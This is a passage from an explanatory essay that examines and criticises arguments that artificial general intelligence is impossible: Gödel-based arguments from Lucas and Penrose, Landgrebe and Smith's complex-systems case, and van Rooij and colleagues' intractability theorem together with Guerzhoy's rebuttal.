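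Examining a machine will not always reveal whether it is consistent. Koellner gives the example of Peano arithmetic with one extra axiom, the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers that carries a million-dollar prize. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that every whole number passes a certain mechanical test. If it is false, some number fails the test, Peano arithmetic can prove that it fails, and the system contradicts itself. If it is true, all the system's axioms are true, so the system is consistent. To beat this machine, Lucas would have to settle the Riemann hypothesis.

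He could say that an idealised human with unlimited time would settle it. But Koellner points out that step 4 requires this human to recognise the consistency of every consistent system, which no Turing machine can do. Assuming that the human has this ability therefore assumes the argument's conclusion.

Lucas tries to solve the problem by arguing that humans are consistent, so a machine that correctly models a human must be consistent too. He admits that people contradict themselves, but says these contradictions are mistakes, which people correct when they notice them. He also argues that if people were inconsistent systems, they would be willing to assert anything, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence. Finally, he thinks people can reasonably assert their own consistency on informal grounds.

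This is a sensible description of how people behave, but it doesn't provide the knowledge step 4 requires. Someone can be determined to remove contradictions and still have one that nobody has found. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which looked like common sense until it turned out to be inconsistent.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be machines, but inconsistent ones. Lucas replied that such a machine would affirm anything, and that a rule to suppress contradictions would make it arbitrary. His reply is true of a simple theorem-prover but not of computers in general. A program that prints "2 + 2 = 5" breaks no rule of its processor, so a computer can run flawlessly and still produce fallible opinions, even contradictory ones, without asserting everything.

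Lucas also considers a machine, suggested by the logician Hartley Rogers, that tries out unproved conjectures as axioms and drops them if they lead to contradictions. He says that Gödel's method would defeat this machine too, because it would still follow rules, and so he treats it as one more formal system. But Gödel's theorem in its usual form applies to sets of sentences that a machine can list without ever retracting one. A machine that retracts sentences may eventually settle on a set that no machine could list in that way. Lucas's argument therefore does not apply to it directly, although a related theorem of Alfred Tarski's shows that it still could not settle on all the truths of arithmetic and no falsehoods.

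### Penrose's two arguments

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and reworked it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He speaks of soundness, a stricter condition than consistency. A sound system proves only true sentences. For example, Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is consistent but not sound.

Penrose's first conclusion in the later book is that mathematicians do not use an algorithm that they could know to be sound. Chalmers accepts this, because they might still use a sound algorithm without being able to tell that it is sound. Penrose tries to rule this out by arguing that the algorithm would consist of axioms and simple rules, each of which mathematicians would surely recognise as valid. But an algorithm that reproduces human reasoning might be a simulation of a whole brain. Someone could in principle convert it into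 axioms and rules, but the rules might be as complicated as the brain, and nobody could tell by inspection whether they were valid.

The second argument avoids this problem by supposing that a mathematician knows which formal system he is. In Chalmers's simplified version, it runs:

1. Suppose I know that the formal system F captures my reasoning.
2. I know that I am sound, so I know that F is sound.
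3. Let F′ be F with the added statement "F captures my reasoning". Adding a true statement to a sound system leaves it sound, so I know that F′ is sound.
4. So I know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
5. F′ cannot prove that sentence.
6. But under the supposition, I can prove only what F′ can prove. This is a contradiction.

Strictly, this shows only that I can't *know* that I am F. Chalmers still thinks that would be a serious result, because it would mean we couldn't discover which system a person is, even through brain research. He finds no obvious mistake in steps 3 to 6 and instead criticizes step 2, where the mathematician claims to know that he is sound.

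### A sentence for the machine and one for the mathematician

An example shows why that claim causes trouble. Take a computer, M, that prints sentences, and a mathematician called Anna. Give each of them a sentence:

- For M: "M will never print this sentence."
- For Anna: "Anna will never believe this sentence."

If M prints its sentence, it has printed a falsehood. So if M prints only truths, it never prints the sentence, which is therefore true. Anna can believe M's sentence if she has reason to trust M, but she has the same problem with her own sentence, which is false if she believes it. If she never believes it, it is true, and M could print it even though she cannot consistently accept it. Saying that she can "see" its truth without believing it would not help.

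C. H. Whiteley is usually credited with using a sentence like Anna's against Lucas. He compared Lucas's argument to a conjuring trick in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), his reply in the same journal, but did not claim that minds are machines.

Anna can avoid contradiction by leaving her sentence alone, unless she is also certain that her beliefs are consistent. Chalmers, who credits Daryl McCullough with the idea, proves this with a sentence G built from code numbers, so nothing depends on the English words "this sentence". Suppose that Anna draws simple conclusions from her beliefs, notices what she believes, and knows that she does both. Then:

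1. G is true exactly when Anna does not believe G.
2. If Anna believed G, she would conclude that she does not believe G. She would also notice that she does. So she would believe a contradiction.
3. Anna can work out step 2 for herself.
4. She is certain that she believes no contradiction, so she concludes that she does not believe G.
5. By step 1, that amounts to concluding G. So she now believes G, and by step 2 she believes a contradiction.

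Penrose blamed his contradiction on the supposition that a formal system captures his reasoning, but a similar contradiction arises here without assuming that Anna is a computer. One could blame a different assumption, such as Anna's ability to notice her beliefs, but Penrose relies on assumptions of this kind too. Anna may still think she is very likely consistent, but Penrose needs more than that, because he is talking about what mathematicians can know beyond any challenge. McCullough concludes, in a passage quoted in Sarma's *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* (2006), that people have a limited ability to reason about their own reasoning, and that this gives them no advantage over computers.

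Logicians have found further problems when formalizing the second argument. According to Shapiro's *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, it seems to need a notion of truth that applies without restriction, even to sentences about truth, and this makes the premises inconsistent. Stern's *Penrose’s New Argument and Paradox* shows that no consistent theory can express the argument in a straightforward way. Stern finds a theory in which Penrose's general strategy works, but judges the resulting argument implausible. Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018) constructs a system that handles sentences about truth more carefully, and the argument is invalid in that system.

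Not all of this opposition comes from enthusiasm for AI. Feferman considers a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but says that Penrose's argument does nothing to strengthen that view. He lists technical errors in the book, though he doesn't think they defeat the argument by themselves. He doubts the computational model because he thinks mathematicians find proofs through insight and experience, not by mechanically searching through every possible proof. That is a fair point about exhaustive search, but computers can use other methods, and some recent programs have used them to find new proofs.

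### Non-computable physics in the brain

If mathematicians could do something no algorithm can do, their brains would need a physical process that no computer can simulate. Penrose accepts this consequence, although it contradicts the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. Ordinary quantum mechanics would not supply such a process, so he proposes new physics.

In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of several states, which collapses to a single state when someone measures it. The standard theory treats the outcome as random. Penrose thinks that gravity makes superpositions collapse even without measurement, after a time of roughly ħ/E, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the states. Superpositions of larger masses collapse sooner. He also thinks that the outcome is neither random nor the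 result of any algorithm. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff think this process happens in microtubules, protein tubes that help give cells their shape.

One difficulty is that the brain is warm, and heat disturbs superpositions. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that superpositions in microtubules would disappear at least ten billion times faster than neurons fire. Hameroff and his colleagues objected that he had analysed the wrong model. They calculated a lifetime about ten million times longer, still far shorter than the 25 milliseconds they were aiming for, and suggested several ways the brain might protect the superpositions for longer.

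Even if these problems have a solution, a process that no algorithm can reproduce isn't necessarily useful for mathematics. An endless series of coin tosses almost certainly won't match the output of any algorithm, but nobody can prove theorems with it. The process in the brain would have to produce the right mathematical answers, and Penrose doesn't explain how it would. Chalmers thinks that readers who reject the argument from Gödel have little reason to accept that physics is non-computable. That seems right, because the argument was the main reason for looking for such physics.

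### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel gave his view in a lecture in 1951. Let K be everything that an idealised mathematician, with unlimited time and no lapses of attention, could ever prove about arithmetic, and assume that all of it is true. Suppose some machine produces exactly K. By the incompleteness theorem, there is a true sentence that the machine can't produce. It can't produce the negation either, because the negation is false. Since the machine's output is the same as K, the idealised mathematician can't settle the sentence either. So at least one of these statements is true:

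- No machine produces exactly what the human mind can prove, i.e. the mind surpasses every finite machine in mathematics.
- Some problems of arithmetic are unsolvable for the human mind, by any proof it could ever conceive.

Gödel's two alternatives, that the human mind surpasses any finite machine and that there are mathematical problems it can never solve, could both be true. Gödel believed the first but didn't claim to have proved it, because he thought a proof would require a solution to the paradoxes about truth. Since the brain appeared to him to be a finite machine, he thought the first alternative implied that the mind can do more than the brain. Penrose instead attributes the mind's abilities to the brain, and proposes that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate.

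Gödel also saw that a mathematician's mind could be a machine without contradiction, as long as the mathematician either did not know the machine's exact program or did not know that the program was correct. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised the same possibility in his 1967 criticism of Lucas. According to Krajewski (2020), the essence of the later refutations of Lucas and Penrose is already in Gödel's work.

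Koellner makes the possibility precise in a formal theory of provability and truth, drawing on results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson. The theory is very generous to Lucas. Its idealised mathematician knows every truth of elementary logic, even those with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Given these assumptions:

| Claim about the idealised mathematician | Compatible with the theory? |
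|---|---|
| Some Turing machine produces exactly what she can prove | Yes |
| She knows that some Turing machine does so | Yes |
| There is a particular Turing machine that she knows does so | No |

In this theory, an idealized mathematician can know that she is a Turing machine, but she cannot know which one. Lucas and Penrose have an argument against her knowing which machine she is, but they need to refute the claim that she is a machine at all. Koellner's result shows that no argument from the theory's assumptions can do this, and he finds it hard to see what other assumptions Lucas and the early Penrose were relying on. The result doesn't show that people *are* machines, and someone could still introduce a new assumption that rules it out.

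### What the theorem does limit

No consistent formal system can settle every question of arithmetic. This limit applies to any computer program that lists proven theorems and never retracts one, regardless of its speed or memory. It also applies to people if their mathematical reasoning is computable. So a machine that can answer every question is logically impossible, and so is superintelligence if it is defined as that ability.

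A machine could outdo humans without being able to prove every truth of arithmetic. To use Gödel's theorem to rule this out, someone would have to find a problem that people can solve and computers can't, and the theorem doesn't provide one. People will only ever write down a finite number of proofs. In principle, someone could add every true theorem that people ever prove to Peano arithmetic as an axiom, producing a formal system that contains them all. This would be an impractical way to build a mathematician, but it means that the theorem doesn't prevent computers from proving anything that mathematicians will actually prove.

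Even if Lucas's argument worked, machines could still be capable of a great deal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* says that if Lucas succeeded, he would refute the view that a machine could have the same cognitive abilities as humans. But Lucas accepts that a machine might be much better than a human mind in nearly all respects. He calls the question it cannot answer "niggling, even trivial", and a second computer could answer it. He even allows that a sufficiently complicated construction of valves and relays might get its own Gödel question right, in which case he would call it a mind rather than a machine.

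## The argument that human intelligence cannot be modelled

Lucas and Penrose looked for something in mathematics that people can do and computers can't. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith take a different approach. They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, but claim that nobody will ever find the mathematics a computer would need to do what a brain does. In a review of their book, Simon (2023) calls its main argument original.

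Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, give a simplified version, which runs roughly as follows:

1. An AGI needs an intelligence at least comparable to that of humans.
2. The only way to engineer one is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
3. To emulate a system's behaviour, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts it.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
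5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. So nobody can emulate it, and AGI is impossible.

They mean that it will never happen, and they say the same about a machine as intelligent as a crow. Faster chips would not help, because computers execute algorithms and algorithms implement mathematical models, so without the right model there is no algorithm to run.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one of them.

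### What makes a system complex

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", which may be very complicated but whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. USI's *The mathematical limitations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a Swiss university's account of a seminar on their book, gives the motion of the planets and a combustion engine as examples of logic systems. Its examples of complex systems include the global climate, the stock market and living organisms.

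In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith list six properties of complex systems, which mean roughly this:

- **Evolutionary character:** new elements and new kinds of behaviour appear over time.
- **Dependent interactions:** the parts affect one another, so nobody can understand them one at a time.
- **Force overlay:** several physical forces act together.
- **Non-equilibrium dynamics:** energy keeps flowing through the system, so it never settles down.
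- **Context dependence:** the same part behaves differently in different surroundings.
- **No stable phase space:** the range of states open to the system itself changes.

The book adds that complex systems are non-ergodic, which the next part explains, and non-Markovian, which means that their next step depends on their past states as well as their current one.

The brain plausibly has all these properties, but they do not alone show that it cannot be modelled. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport points out that the book also describes complex systems as ones that cannot be modelled well enough for reliable technological predictions. If this is what "complex" means, step 4 is true almost by definition, but Landgrebe and Smith can't call the brain complex until they have shown that no such model of it is possible. If "complex" means having the six properties, the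 brain easily qualifies, but step 4 needs a proof. Rapaport also notes that Landgrebe and Smith cite as an authority a textbook by Thurner and colleagues that calls complex systems "algorithmic" and rejects the idea that they are incomprehensible.

Landgrebe and Smith's view allows for partial models of human intelligence, which *Why machines do not understand* (2023) compares to weather forecasts, since these emulate the weather only in part. According to USI, forecasts are detailed and reliable for a few days and only general after that. But a forecast has to match the actual weather. A weather model run for a simulated year still produces plausible storms and dry spells, just not the ones that occur. Similarly, a machine that kept producing sensible thoughts would be good enough for AGI, even if they were not the thoughts of any particular person.

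### Ergodic and non-ergodic processes

If ten thousand people each roll a fair die once, their average will be about 3.5. If one person rolls it ten thousand times, the average will also be about 3.5. A process is ergodic, with respect to some measured quantity, if the average over one very long history almost certainly equals the average across all possible histories:

lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

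Here X(t) is the quantity at time t, and E[X] is its average across all possible histories. The process is non-ergodic if the average over time never settles, or if it has some chance of settling on a value other than E[X].

Now suppose that at birth half of all people receive a die with only ones, and the other half a die with only sixes. The average across people is still 3.5, but each person's average is either 1 or 6. Watching one person's rolls for a lifetime reveals nothing about the people with the other die. An ergodic system is not split into separate groups like these.

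Landgrebe and Smith take a less obvious example from Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem In Economics*. A player bets on repeated coin tosses. Heads adds 50% to the player's wealth and tails takes away 40%, so each toss multiplies it by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chance. The average across players grows by 5% a round:

(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05

But a single player who keeps going will get heads about half the time. One head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the long-run factor per round is

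√0.9 ≈ 0.949,

a loss of about 5%. If everyone starts with $100, the four equally likely results after two rounds are $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, yet three players out of four have lost money. After 100 rounds the average is about $13,150, while the median player has 52 cents. About 86% of players have less than they started with, and a few enormous fortunes pull up the average.

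The game shows that the two averages can differ, but it doesn't support the claim that non-ergodic processes are beyond mathematics. Anyone who knows the two multipliers can work out what happens to the average and to the typical player. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which they think lack its regularity. In that case, the lack of regularity, rather than non-ergodicity alone, prevents modelling. Peters himself responds to the problem mathematically, by developing an alternative to the standard economic model of decisions, and reports a laboratory experiment that compares the two.

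### From averages to machine learning

Most machine learning adjusts a program until its average error on a set of examples is as small as possible:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The program is f, the n examples consist of inputs xᵢ and desired outputs yᵢ, and ℓ measures how bad each error is. Engineers want a small error on future cases too. The usual theory guarantees this, given enough examples, only if the future cases come from the same probability distribution as the examples. If they come from a different one, which researchers call distribution shift, a low error on the examples doesn't guarantee a low error on future cases.

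*There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019) describes a spam filter that learns from the emails people have moved to their spam folders. If the filter gets 99% of last year's emails right and scammers then change their wording, its accuracy might stay at 99% or fall to 50%, and we can't tell which from last year's score.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that human intelligence and its environment are both non-ergodic. They conclude that nobody can take an adequate sample of human behaviour, so a machine will always face distribution shift.

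This inference does not hold in general, because a process can be non-ergodic without any distribution shift. In the example with the ones and sixes, a program trained on many people would learn that half of them roll ones and half roll sixes, and this would always stay true. The program would go wrong only if all its data came from one person. The inference is more convincing for human history as a whole, because there is only one history, and a machine trained on its past has to work in its future.

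### Does a missing guarantee make AGI impossible?

A machine without a guarantee might still succeed. Suppose two programs have learned to add three-digit numbers without mistakes, one by storing every answer in a table and the other by learning the rule for carrying digits. Neither is guaranteed to handle a distribution shift to ten-digit numbers. The first program fails on them, but the second gets every sum right.

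We do not know whether machines can learn rules that work as well for human life as carrying digits does for addition. Landgrebe and Smith "remain confident" that learning systems cannot stay reliable as conditions keep changing. They may be right, but they have not proved it.

Machines also don't have to stop learning after training. A spam filter can update itself on this week's emails. Landgrebe and Smith say in the book that the results of even an approximate model of a complex system will deviate exponentially from reality. That would ruin a forecast of a year of events, but it is much less of a problem for a program that keeps observing events and correcting itself, as people do when they cross a busy road.

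Humans have no guarantee that the future will resemble the past either. The philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that past experience can't prove it will. A driver from a hot country who meets black ice for the first time may well skid off the road.

Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". People do often cope well with new situations, and they learn to talk from far less text than a language model needs. But evolution and childhood both prepare the brain. The definition also undermines the argument from missing guarantees. If brains cope without a guarantee, then a physical system can cope without one, and the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that computers can't. Landgrebe and Smith would have to identify what brains do differently and explain why no computer could do it.

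### Impossible, or not yet possible?

When Landgrebe and Smith call something impossible in the book, they mostly mean that mathematics rules it out. One of their examples is the halting problem, which is to write a checker that can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. No such checker can exist. If it did, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

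Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof about complex systems. He separates two claims:

- Nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems.
- There cannot be such a method.

Much of the book examines existing methods and argues that each one fails. Even if all these arguments are correct, they support only the first claim, because they don't cover methods that nobody has invented yet. Rapaport also doubts that the book covers every existing method. The book says there are three types of logic that a Turing machine can compute, and he names three more. Researchers at the university where he and Smith work have used one of these additional types in AI for some 40 years.

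Landgrebe and Smith anticipate the objection. They say a suitable new method would have to be an even greater advance than calculus, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded that such an advance would never come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and suggests that physicists before Newton could have ruled out calculus in the same way.

He also rejects their comparison between AGI and a perpetual motion machine. Well-established laws of physics forbid perpetual motion, but no known law forbids a model of the brain.

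The n-body problem, another of the book's examples of mathematical impossibility, works against the argument because it has useful approximate solutions. The problem is to predict how several bodies move under one another's gravity. Mathematicians have no general formula for three or more bodies, yet computers can calculate the orbits step by step, accurately enough to send probes to Saturn.

The 2026 paper makes the thesis less clear. Its abstract says that AGI is "mathematically impossible", but its discussion refers to the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models. The practical claim is much more plausible, since nobody has a model of the whole brain or knows how to get one, but it does not justify the word "never".

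### Abilities without a model of the brain

Even if nobody ever manages to model a brain, AGI would still be possible if step 2 is false and engineers can build it without emulating one.

Rapaport thinks most AI researchers need only a simulation, which gives the same outputs by any method, and not an emulation, which must also use the same method. For example, two programs that sort a list of names by different procedures simulate each other but do not emulate each other. Human abilities also vary, so an AGI would only have to fall within the human range.

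Landgrebe and Smith set a much higher standard. In discussing self-driving cars, they ask for the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Rapaport replies that human drivers don't meet that standard either, and that the cars should be judged by whether they cause fewer serious accidents in total.

Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith's argument to the claim that nobody can get to the moon because no ladder is long enough. He suspects a perfect model would even be a hindrance. A hot-air balloonist who tried to follow every molecule of gas would have far more information than one who watched the temperature, but would fly worse. People also act on incomplete models of the world.

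People can also produce a system with an ability without modelling a brain that has it. Farmers bred dogs to herd sheep without knowing what a neuron was. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the best human players without a model of their brains. Landgrebe and Smith accept that such programs outperform people, but say that the method works only in confined settings with fixed rules. That limit is reasonable, but the example still shows that emulating the brain is not the only way to match a human ability. Landgrebe and Smith therefore need a separate reason to think it is the only way to match all of them.

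Landgrebe and Smith argue in their 2019 paper that theories of intelligence that ignore humans quickly turn into speculation. If intelligence is the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, they say, a one-millimetre worm would be intelligent because it can reproduce in a compost heap. This is a good reason to use human abilities as the standard, but not to copy the human brain. In the same paper, they allow that something without our kind of DNA or neurons could evolve to hold convincing conversations, if it had real intentions, could modify itself and had enough time.

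The argument also uses "model" in two senses. In one sense, a model is any mathematical function, and computers run only models because every program computes such a function. In step 4, a model is an accurate description of a particular system. A pocket calculator doesn't describe anyone's brain, yet it adds better than its owner. So even if nobody can accurately describe the brain, computers might be able to do what it does.

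### The prediction about dialogue

Landgrebe and Smith's 2019 paper applied the argument to conversation. They claimed that there can be no mathematical model of how people behave in dialogue, and therefore no program that can do the same. Since they consider this ability necessary for AGI, they concluded that AGI is impossible. They described three "insurmountable hurdles":

1. Dialogue does not meet the conditions for any known type of mathematical model.
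2. Conversations vary so much that nobody could collect enough of them to train a machine.
3. Much of what people mean is implicit, and a machine can't recover all of it from their words.

They illustrate the first hurdle with a conversation between Mary and Jack. In the seventh round, Mary says something that Jack can understand only by thinking back to the third. It also reminds him of an experience she knows nothing about, so his answer surprises her. The conversation is not Markovian, because Jack's answer depends on more than the previous remark. But a program can take the whole conversation into account before each reply. It can't access Jack's private memories, but neither can Mary, and she can still talk to him.

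The paper said that XiaoIce, a popular Microsoft chatbot at the time, gave bland answers and became less coherent as a conversation went on, so anyone would immediately notice it was a machine. OpenAI's GPT-2, which had learned to predict the next word in a text, answered only 4.1% of questions correctly in the one dialogue-related test it had taken. The paper also ruled out reinforcement learning, where a program learns from scores, arguing that nobody could define a meaningful score for a conversation. It said that expecting proper use of language to emerge once computers had enough storage and power was "magical thinking".

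Landgrebe and Smith's book came out in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, as *In Our Own Image* (2024) recounts. They wrote that it was impossible even to begin collecting the data for a network that responds appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. OpenAI built ChatGPT by training a much larger model than GPT-2 to predict text, and then used reinforcement learning with scores based on human ratings. Rapaport wrote in 2024 that ChatGPT arguably does respond appropriately to whole conversations, although he denies that it understands what it says. Landgrebe and Smith's pessimism about what these methods could achieve in conversation was therefore badly wrong.

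Its strictest claim is harder to test. To count as strong evidence of AGI, a machine would have to meet four criteria:

- It can hold convincing conversations of any length, without the other person having to make a special effort.
- It does more than react to what the person says.
- It speaks aloud.
- It sees the person and responds to gestures and facial expressions.

A chatbot that only exchanges text fails the last two. Some newer systems accept speech and video, but no finite test can show that a machine could sustain a conversation for *any* length of time. Still, the book calls mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI. By that standard, every improvement in machine dialogue is some evidence against the impossibility thesis.

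Landgrebe and Smith did not change their minds after ChatGPT. According to USI, Smith repeated at the seminar in March 2023 that training data would have to vary as much as the situations the machine will encounter, which he considers impossible for human language. The seminar report says their theory explains ChatGPT's limitations in "extreme" contexts such as scientific or philosophical language. This is a much narrower criticism than in 2019, when they thought people would be able to tell a machine from a human in ordinary conversation.

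In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith predict that properly designed tests will show that machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". A token is a word or part of a word. Taken literally, the prediction is already false, because almost any email-length message is a sequence of words that nobody has written before, and chatbots answer such messages all the time. Landgrebe and Smith may mean situations that differ in kind from everything in the training data. That prediction could still be true, but it concerns test results, so mathematics alone can't establish it.

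## The argument that human-like ability cannot be learned in feasible time

Landgrebe and Smith call AGI mathematically impossible, but they have no theorem about minds comparable to Turing's theorem about logic. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues try to prove one in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They grant that human cognition is a form of computation, so a computer could have it in principle. But they claim that achieving this through machine learning is impossible in practice, because no method, present or future, could do it in a realistic amount of time.

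### When a problem outgrows every computer

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. In exponential time, such as 2ⁿ, every unit added to the input multiplies the work. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would need:

| Input size n | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
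|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.008 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
| 40 | 0.06 milliseconds | 18 minutes |
| 60 | 0.2 milliseconds | 37 years |
| 80 | 0.5 milliseconds | 38 million years |

Faster hardware hardly helps with the last column. In the same time, a computer a million times faster could handle inputs 100 times larger if the algorithm takes n³ steps, but only 20 units larger if it takes 2ⁿ steps.

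NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. One example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions like "A is true or B is false or C is true" can all hold at once. Checking one assignment of true and false is quick, but the number of possible assignments doubles with each added variable. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. SAT is NP-hard, and nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for it.

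Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for NP-hard problems, which they write as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. "Intractable" therefore usually means intractable if P ≠ NP or a similar assumption is true. Even then, the assumption rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. Van Rooij and colleagues go slightly further than NP-hardness alone allows when they say that scaling up will consume "astronomical" resources, because some rates of growth lie between polynomial and exponential.

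### The learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to train an AI on examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it, b. Both are strings of zeros and ones, and n is the length of the string that describes a situation. The examples come from a probability distribution D. For each situation, some set Bₛ of the possible behaviours B counts as human-like. The problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, is:

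- **Given:** a size limit K, and a way to draw examples from D.
- **Task:** find a program A, no longer than K, that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of blind guessing. The functions δ(n) and ε(n) may be tiny, but they must be "non-negligible", meaning that for some fixed d they stay above 1/nᵈ once n is large enough. If 8 of 1,024 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 0.78% of the time. With n = 100 and ε(n) = 1/n², the program needs to succeed only 0.79% of the time, and the training method may fail on most attempts.

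The other conditions also make the task easier. The data contain no errors, drawing an example takes no resources, and some algorithm that behaves in a human-like way is guaranteed to exist. The programs must come from a class at least as expressive as simple neural networks, logic circuits or finite-state machines. These programs can all be fast to run, so the difficulty lies entirely in finding the right one. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the real task is at least as hard as this simplified one.

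### The proof

The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which van Rooij and colleagues themselves call somewhat unnatural and unconnected to human cognition. It supplies examples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, along with a size limit k. It also comes with a promise that one of two things is true:

- Some efficient program no longer than k predicts y from x every time.
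- No program that short predicts y with a probability above ½ + 1/2^(nᶜ), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. For large n this is practically a coin toss.

The task is to say which. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that this is NP-hard, which settled a question that had been open for three decades. Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

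1. Suppose some method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour, and set K = k.
3. Run M on these examples to get a program A.
4. Test A on fresh examples and count its correct answers.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times and keep the best program.
6. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

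If a perfect program exists, each run of M has at least a small probability of finding a program that beats chance. With a probability of 1% per run, the chance that 1,000 runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000. If no short program beats chance, M cannot find one however often it runs. So steps 3 to 6 almost always give the right answer, and they take polynomial time. But Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so M cannot exist unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm that may use random choices. The result, which van Rooij and colleagues call the Ingenia Theorem, is:

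*AI-by-Learning is intractable.*

They infer that the AI systems of the next few decades will be "decoys", which look human-like in casual tests but fail rigorous ones. They extend this to single capacities such as language and perception, because each must also handle an unlimited range of situations.

### Arbitrary data and human data

The proof goes wrong in step 2, where it runs M on data that have nothing to do with humans, even though M was supposed to learn from human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies this as the central flaw. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on Perfect-vs-Chance.

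The appendix to the proof requires M to learn "regardless of the distribution" the examples come from. The proof works with that requirement, but M must then be able to learn any pattern that a short, efficient program can produce. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no feasible method is likely to do that. A theorem that only required M to learn human behaviour would be new and important, but van Rooij and colleagues have not proved it.

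To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with "labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no program can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, yet neural networks learned to do so in 2012. The proof would also apply to sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which a beginner could program in a few minutes.

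The low bar makes the theorem look strong, but it also makes the theorem's application to humans easy to test. Suppose the situation is a piece of text and the behaviour is the next word somebody wrote. A program that guesses at random among 50,000 words is right 0.002% of the time, and language models do thousands of times better. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that results at one input size cannot refute a theorem about what happens as n grows. That is true, but people only face situations of limited size, and the theorem does not give the size at which learning becomes infeasible, so it does not show that learning is infeasible at the sizes people face.

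They respond to impressive demonstrations by saying that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't testing it critically enough, and they cite studies where apparent abilities disappeared under harder tests. Those studies are evidence about the systems tested, but they don't show that the theorem explains the mistakes, which could have many other causes. Their claim that AI will be wrong in "exponentially many situations" doesn't help their case much either. If situations are strings of 100 bits, a program that is right 99.99% of the time is still wrong in about 10²⁶ of them.

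### Can the proof be repaired?

According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij and her colleagues emphasise one restriction on D, that a computer must be able to generate examples from it in polynomial time. But this restriction excludes very little. Even a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can feasibly reverse it, meets the condition. Human behaviour is much more orderly. Chess players make legal moves, and even that excludes most conceivable distributions. A report in Neerlandistiek (2024) of a talk gives the theorem with a qualification, that learning is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". The dispute is largely about whether such assumptions are available.

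One might try to repair the argument by looking for patterns in human behaviour that are hard to learn. People can follow almost any algorithm with pencil and paper, so some of what they write could be the output of a hash function. Guerzhoy replies that the intermediate steps would often be on the paper too, and including them in the data may make the task easy. Leaving them out could make the task hard but uninteresting. Nobody can predict a message encrypted with a secret random key, so a machine does not need to do so to be as intelligent as a person.

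A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some patterns over others. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no method is best on arbitrary problems, but a method can suit a particular subject very well. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet, for example, had a design suited to natural images. A poorly matched method can need too many examples even for simple rules. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) reports this problem when ordinary neural network training is used to learn some rules that a short program could express. Trying all programs in order of length needs few examples but takes exponential time, so the paper aims to avoid the full search.

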